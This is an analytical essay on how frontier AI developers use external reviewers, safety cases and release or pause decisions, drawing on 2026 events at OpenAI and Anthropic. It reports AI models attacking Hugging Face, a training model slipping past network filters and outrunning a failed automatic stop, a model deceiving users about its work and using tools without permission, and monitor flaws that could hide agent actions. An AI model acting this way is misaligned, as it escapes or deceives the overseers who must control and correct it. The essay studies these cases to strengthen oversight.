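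Now suppose the developer can choose its reviewers and suppress their reviews. It hires five of the better reviewers, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes one favourable review if it gets any. A flawed case has an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one approval (1 − 0.7⁵), so after reading the published review, the public should still put the chance of a fatal flaw at 8.5 per cent. The reviewer who wrote it was competent and honest, but readers learn very little from her review because they don't know about the other four. A developer should therefore announce each review when commissioning it, and give up the right to veto publication.

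Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps elect the company's directors, could already make some of these choices, because it can request an outside review of a risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, and thinks it should next time.

Payment influences evaluators more slowly. An evaluator that earns most of its income from two developers can't easily afford to offend either. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay for the evaluators' work and says they need a viable business model. Developers could pay into a common fund that assigns and pays reviewers, so that no reviewer would owe her job to the company she reviews.

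Reviewers need access to the developer's documents. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the outside reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had done a formal hazard analysis, because the company had not published one. Reviewers also need to talk to staff, who can tell them which documents to ask for.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explained why testing a finished model is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, much of the risk depends on the company's own procedures, and models may recognise when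 they are being tested. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to become an embedded evaluator. But the attack on Hugging Face supports the conclusion, because a test of the finished model would have come too late to prevent the attack.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-level access. It said that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for METR at Anthropic come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Those for Apollo come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and from Apollo's statement, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

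| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Material relevant to four agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything it can't share for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
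| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings on risks, incidents or its practices, but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's terms are much better than in March, when Anthropic could veto its review, but not all of Anthropic's evaluators have such terms. Reuters describes three tiers of reviewers, and those in the lowest need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, is one of these. If it publishes a favourable review, readers should remember that Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one.

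OpenAI's terms are more restrictive, especially about access to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved, but must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains in the article that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

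Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. That is a valuable safeguard, but it helps only with what employees have told Apollo, and the engineer who knows that the scoring program was broken may not be on the approved list.

An employee may also be afraid to speak. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, its staff may now think it safer to avoid evaluators. Balesni says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak.

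The other three OpenAI agreements differ from Apollo's. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities there. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't fulfil Altman's promise of employee-like access. He is right about Apollo, at least, because it can discuss only four topics, and only with OpenAI staff on a list.

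### Accords and audit laws

OpenAI presented its agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The September 2026 accord, which Anthropic also signed, commits companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. It is voluntary, so it adds a public promise that critics can hold against a company that breaks it, but leaves the company to choose the reviewer and negotiate the terms.

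State law could take some of these choices away from developers. Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits, and California has considered a registry of AI auditors. A legal duty to have an audit would prevent a developer from going without one, but an auditor whom the developer picked and paid could still be too lenient. A registry can help the public find out who the auditors are and whether they are qualified, but registration alone doesn't give an auditor the right to see transcripts. A law that dealt with both problems would require an audit by a registered auditor, have someone other than the developer assign the auditor, and protect the auditor's access and right to publish.

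Courts can sometimes obtain evidence that a developer would not show to an invited reviewer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case proceeds, the state may be able to demand OpenAI's internal records. But a lawsuit usually comes after the harm, which an earlier review could have helped prevent.

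### What a favourable review leaves unchecked

Reviewers also depend on what the developer has noticed. In March, METR was reassured by the absence of major incidents with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had not yet found the January breach by an early version of the model, so it could not have told METR about it. An embedded reviewer who can search transcripts herself is more likely to find such an incident, though she too would have to rely on automated searches.

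Dishonesty would be even harder to detect. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective compute, and in 2025 it had one interview to test a long list of assurances. A developer determined to mislead reviewers could probably have done so under those conditions.

A company can also cite a favourable review for more than the reviewer checked. METR's 2025 agreement covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and similar models. It did not cover whether they could help a novice to make a biological weapon, because Anthropic's report left that out. "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would therefore be misleading in a general statement about the models' safety. Apollo's four claims at OpenAI are also narrow:

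- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Even if Apollo confirmed all four, it would not have shown that the models' safeguards can stop a criminal or that thieves can't steal the weights.

Reviewers can make such overstatement harder by reporting on each claim separately. METR does this in both sabotage reviews, using tables that grade each claim's reasoning and evidence and give METR's level of agreement. A developer that cites a review should repeat any reservation that bears on its conclusion. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic could have written: "METR agrees that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is very low, but is uncertain whether our tests would have revealed hidden goals. Its conclusion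 relied partly on several weeks of public use."

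## The release decision and what should reverse it

Outside reviewers can criticise a safety case, but an executive decides whether to release the model, usually without having run any of the tests or written any of the argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that she cannot decide well or be accountable for the outcome unless she understands what she is approving.

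A good safety case used to be evidence that at least its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues argue that this may no longer hold, because developers are in such a hurry that people scrutinise the documents less, and because AI can write a document that looks coherent when nobody at the company understands the system. They therefore want developers to produce separate evidence of understanding that an auditor can inspect.

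### What the person who signs must understand

On this method, the executive has to understand four things:

- The safety justification, meaning the claims, argument and evidence that the system is safe to deploy.
- The system in its context, which includes M's tools and the environment it will work in.
- The decision, including what it is for and what follows if it is wrong.
- The choice of decision, meaning why the company is considering this option and not another.

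An executive could fully understand the case for releasing M on a website and still decide badly, because she should have been asking whether to try M with 50 customers first. Barrett and colleagues therefore don't count her understanding of anything else unless she can defend her choice of which decision to consider.

The developer's experts prepare an Understanding Basis, which explains why the available understanding is enough for this decision. They start from a safety case in the Assurance 2.0 form and add checks. One is a search for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not literally true but help people understand how something works. For example, the hospital case treats all untrained users as alike, though some are far more persistent. This is harmless if even the most persistent give up within a day, but it hides the danger if a few keep trying for six months. The experts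 have to show that each simplification is true enough for the decision.

They also compare the case with knowledge from other fields and explain any surprising differences. Finally, they ask whether the case is coherent only because it omits awkward facts or draws the system's boundary too narrowly.

The executive then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case whose top-level claim is that she understands enough to make the decision. She supports this claim by showing that she can do five things. The tests in this table are illustrations for the hospital example.

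| Capability | A test for the executive |
|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the three supporting claims lead to the top-level claim. |
| Explain | Tell a hospital manager, in her own words, why M is unlikely to help an attacker. |
| Predict | Say what happens to the claim if M also gets a tool for sending email. |
| Challenge | Find the flaw in a plausible argument that somebody has altered. |
| Revise | Say how the claim would have to change if the red team had worked for two weeks instead of six. |

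The statement lists what she does not fully understand. For each item, she records how far she understands it and whether her decision depends on understanding it. She may not know how the scoring program works internally, and this may not matter if she knows how often it makes mistakes. But if she can't say why an untrained attacker would succeed no more than once in 100 cases, she has a serious gap, because the whole calculation depends on that figure. She must then learn why, justify relying on somebody who understands it, or not make the decision.

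She also records any unease. Someone has to investigate it, and if the investigation doesn't resolve it, it becomes a defeater, which the developer must answer like any other. OpenAI could have used such a rule when its testers said the GPT-4o update felt slightly off.

### The RobotCorp trial

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. RobotCorp requires a very low risk of injury and wants losses from faulty code to stay below $10 million. Over 12 weeks, four people played the experts who build the case and the person who decides.

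The team began with Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming but couldn't use it, because it relies on Google's own oversight and covers only severe harm, which Barrett's earlier review put at a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. In response, they limited the agent to the product development team and widened their description of the system to include the robots' surroundings and the process for checking software, where they could add controls. By the end, they were deciding whether to pay for better controls and more evidence rather than whether to deploy the agent.

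Comparing their case with British guidance on disloyal employees also showed that they had not considered whether the agent might influence RobotCorp's staff or give an outsider access to the company's systems.

The main limit of the trial is that nobody took the tests of understanding that the team devised. The trial therefore shows that a developer can write such tests, but not that an executive who passes them understands more than one who has rehearsed the answers. The team also lacked real evidence about the new controls, so they could only partly check the safety case against evidence and did not assess their confidence in the case. No second team worked on the same problem with an ordinary safety case, so twelve weeks of careful thought might have produced the same improvements without the method.

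A developer could have ten managers study a safety case for a week, give ten others only a summary, and ask assessors who don't know who read what to test all twenty. If the assessors can't tell the two groups apart, the developer should not rely on these tests when deciding whether to release a model.

One encouraging result of the trial was that writing the statements made team members admit they still didn't understand parts of a case they had helped build.

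### When trusting an expert is enough

No executive can reconstruct every argument about a large AI system, so the method lets her mark parts of the case as "warranted deference". For each part, she must know its role in the argument and say why she trusts the people who produced it. Barrett and colleagues do not settle what counts as a good enough reason, especially when a chief executive trusts a technology chief, who trusts a head of research, who trusts the safety engineers.

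A chain like that loses information. If three people in turn each pass on 90 per cent of the serious doubts that reach them, only 73 per cent of the engineers' doubts reach the chief executive (0.9³). She can reduce the loss by picking a few premises at random and asking the engineers about them directly.

Her deference is reasonable if the expert has a record she can check and no stake in the release, and if she can say what would follow from the expert being wrong. On those terms she may well trust an engineer about whether the scoring program works. But the engineer has no special knowledge of how much risk from M hospital patients should bear so that the company can sell it. Barrett and colleagues allow deference on any of the four things she must understand. That seems too permissive for the decision itself and the choice of decision, which she should be able to defend without help.

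### When AI drafts the safety case

AI drafting makes a coherent safety case weaker evidence that the team behind it understands its system. Suppose that teams that understand their system produce a coherent case 90 per cent of the time, and teams that don't produce one 15 per cent of the time. An auditor who starts out 50 per cent sure that a team understands its system should be 86 per cent sure after reading a coherent case. If AI assistance raises the two rates to 95 and 85 per cent, she should be only 53 per cent sure.

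An argument's validity doesn't depend on who writes it, and an AI system may find defeaters that the staff missed. But someone still has to answer for the case, and Barrett and colleagues suggest two tests of whether that person can. The person first defends the case without automated help, then responds to a piece of automated output that is plausible but logically flawed. A developer could use the second test routinely by planting three errors in an AI-written chapter before the executive reads it.

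The problem is greater if the model under assessment drafts its own case. M's objections may be useful, because staff can check them. Its approval is much weaker evidence, since a model with hidden goals would have a reason to approve. The same is true of Claude's review in Anthropic's August risk report.

### Releasing a model anyway

An executive who understands the safety case may conclude that M fails its criterion. Her company may still release M, but it should not then say it believes M is safe. It needs to justify the decision to release M on other grounds.

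Early safety frameworks tried to prevent such decisions. They set conditions under which a developer with insufficient safeguards would halt development and deployment, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge of this kind. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

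The reason for such a condition is that if a careful developer stops when its rivals are equally advanced, the rivals carry on, and the most advanced models may then come from companies that take fewer precautions. OpenAI had made a similar exception in 2025. Its Preparedness Framework, as quoted by AiNews, says OpenAI may adjust its requirements, after a rigorous check, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

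The argument depends on what a release would replace. Suppose M has a 1 per cent chance of contributing to a catastrophe, ten times the developer's limit, and a rival's model has a 2 per cent chance. If everyone who would have used the rival's model uses M instead, releasing M halves the risk. If people use both, the risk rises to about 3 per cent. A developer that relies on the argument therefore needs evidence about whether customers would use M instead of the rival's model, as well as evidence about M itself.

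Critics can also object that every developer is free to reason this way. If three companies are level and each will pause only with a clear lead, none will ever pause. Each company also judges its own lead, and has a financial reason to find it too small. The newsletter Transformer titled its article about the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

Anthropic's defenders could answer that a pledge the company would have broken under pressure protected nobody, and that readers at least know what to expect from the new policy. This defends the policy's honesty well, but it doesn't show that the policy keeps the risk acceptable. A developer in this position should write: "M exceeds our limit. We are releasing it because we think people would otherwise use something more dangerous." Readers could then ask for evidence to support that comparison.

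OpenAI has since proposed a solution to the competitive problem. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards under which any developer must show that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability. A company would then not fall behind for being careful. But the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, and a company that doubts its rivals will comply still has the same reason to go ahead.

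### Which findings should void a claim

A developer should decide before release what would make it withdraw its safety claim ahead of the claim's end date. This table shows what the hospital developer might write down.

| Finding | What happens to the claim | Who can declare this | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user reports that M completed one of the five tasks. | Nobody may rely on it until a tester has checked. | Any tester or engineer on call | M's tool for running code |
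| A second tester confirms the report. | It is void, because M can do what the case says it cannot. | Either tester | Public access to M |
| The test results turn out to come from an earlier version. | It may be true, but it has lost its support. | Whoever maintains the safety case | Public access, until testers repeat the tests |
| Somebody steals M's weights. | It lapses, because one of its assumptions has failed. | The head of security | The developer can't stop the stolen copy, so it must warn hospitals. |

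In most of these cases, nobody has to show that M is dangerous. The developer had the burden of proof when it released M, so it should withdraw its claim that M is safe when it loses the evidence for that claim.

One person should be able to suspend a claim, but restoring it should require more than one. This will lead to some unnecessary suspensions. If 20 people can suspend the claim and each raises a false alarm once every two years, there will be ten a year. If the developer can check each report within a day, it will lose at most ten days a year. Those suspensions will be less disruptive if the developer first disables one tool than if it takes M off the website after every report.

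A rise in capability should also reopen a claim, but the developer has to measure capability well. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants to base its capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Such reasoning could therefore make a model much better at hacking without bringing it closer to a perplexity limit, so a developer would need other triggers too.

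### Who can stop a training run

OpenAI set out its own rules in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

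*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, gives the fullest account of the procedure. After the training team finishes its case, a member of another team writes a dissent report on its possible flaws, with an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must reply. The head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of the three can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. If a problem emerges that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must immediately begin a plan to pause every affected run.

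The vetoes are a change from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, under which a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership can reject the recommendation. If each of the three reviewers independently has a 50 per cent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, a majority vote would stop half of the flawed runs, whereas giving each reviewer a veto would stop 88 per cent. Vetoes also cause more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one sound run in ten, vetoes block 27 per cent of sound runs and a majority vote blocks about 3 per cent.

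But three executives who read the same summary may all miss what it leaves out, and they all work under the same deadlines. Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the board and some technical staff should have vetoes too. He also wants OpenAI to count a model's attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. That is sensible, because a blocked attempt is evidence against the model's alignment even though it supports the claim that the safeguard works.

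IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* says that if a model turns out to be misaligned, the developer should be able to trace every later use of its output, for example as training data or to grade another model. Otherwise the developer might stop one run while the fault spreads through others. It also says that the senior managers responsible for a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This could make them more careful, but it also gives them a reason to avoid discovering that their own case is void, so someone else should have the power to declare it void.

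The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or by customers. By November OpenAI had extended part of the approach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations, but does not make clear when it must.

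### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 provides a test case for these rules. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped all research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet through tools, and reviewed each kind of work separately before resuming it. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned run while it checked its safeguards in smaller runs.

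Its reasons were the attack and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The attack showed that OpenAI could not assume its test environments would contain its models, and Astra's abilities made a containment failure more dangerous. OpenAI was therefore right to stop every kind of work that relied on that assumption, even with models that had done nothing wrong.

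The company also introduced a rule for single alerts. If its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

The next serious alert came on 20 September, when a research model in training got past the network filters and contacted a public chatbot. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers ended it by hand.

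OpenAI had therefore worked out how to notice a problem during a run, but not how to stop the run. One of the rules it proposed eight days later would pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. That rule would not have helped in this case, because somebody had acknowledged the alert. A developer should test its power to stop a model as often as it tests its monitors. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so each research team no longer has to build its own.

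Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI had resumed training after its first pause because it had upgraded its security, but the September escape showed that the upgrades were insufficient. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and running them with tools, for 11 days.

The condition for resuming the work was less clear. OpenAI told Axios that it would restart only when it was "confident" that it had additional safeguards and alignment improvements in place. This condition included no specific test, and nobody outside the company could check it. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed, and training resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier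 AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October.

Finding flaws shows that the search was good enough to find some, but also suggests there may be more. A better condition for resuming would be that, after the repairs, a fresh team of attackers with the same time and resources finds nothing. Outsiders could also confirm the result. In an earlier pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but as of October the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

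### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI also dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not one of the models whose training it had paused. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done for users. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

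Here the company compared a new model with a fixed predecessor and acted on the result. It had not yet published a claim about the new model, so it had none to withdraw. The decision shows that a bad result in its safety tests could stop a launch, which is some evidence that the company takes the tests seriously.

It is less clear what else should have stopped. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and later versions of GPT-6, which is reasonable if the deception arose in the last stage of training. But if it came from the base model, later versions could inherit it, so OpenAI needs to find the cause before reusing that model.

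The reasons for the decision are also open to interpretation. According to RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026), Jain said that OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment when it ships a model to users. Mowshowitz reports that Altman described the decision as a normal part of business, since the model would not have been good for users. Both explanations can be true, because an assistant that lies about its work is dangerous and also a poor product.

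### Whether conduct reveals what a developer believes

On the interpretivist account of group belief, a developer has the beliefs that best explain its conduct. OpenAI's decisions show how hard it can be to identify those beliefs.

A likelihood ratio can measure how strongly a pause in training indicates real concern about containment. Suppose a company that thinks its containment is inadequate would pause 80 per cent of the time, and one that thinks its containment is adequate would pause 5 per cent of the time. A pause then has a likelihood ratio of 16 in favour of real concern. After a public scandal, however, a company that thinks its containment is adequate might pause 40 per cent of the time to reassure customers and regulators, which would lower the ratio to 2. OpenAI paused in August and September while the whole industry was watching, so those pauses are weaker evidence of its beliefs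 than a quiet pause in May would have been.

How much a developer gives up for safety helps to separate the explanations, though not perfectly. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. It also estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. A company that wanted only good publicity could probably have got it by giving up less. But a developer may make the same sacrifices merely out of caution, even if it thinks a breach unlikely, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

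Months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, and told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any security incidents. The delay shows that a company can slow down without having promised to. But an outsider who doesn't know the reason for the delay can't tell what Anthropic believed about the risk.

Commercial pressure can make the opposite conduct just as hard to interpret. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that months before the July attack, two employees emailed executives to warn that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say the company added no precautions.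 Whether the executives thought the tests safe or risky, the warning gave them a specific reason to inquire further. If they did not, a later statement that the testing was safe would have been unwarranted, even if they believed it.

The questions a company avoids can reveal what it believes. Nagel observes that attributing an irrational belief to someone can explain why she avoids thinking about certain subjects. A developer that tests its model thoroughly for everything except the one ability that would block its launch may suspect that the model has that ability. It may also lack the staff to run the test. To distinguish between these explanations, an outsider should ask whether the developer still refuses when someone offers to run the test for free.

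Conduct is therefore better evidence than a bare "we believe M is safe", which a developer can publish without changing anything it does. But conduct is often worse evidence than a detailed statement, because readers can't tell from a pause which claim the company doubts or how strongly. Conduct and statements are most useful together, when the developer has announced in advance what it will do. If the hospital developer publishes its table of findings, and a second tester then confirms that M can complete one of the tasks, anyone can check whether M is still on the website the next morning.
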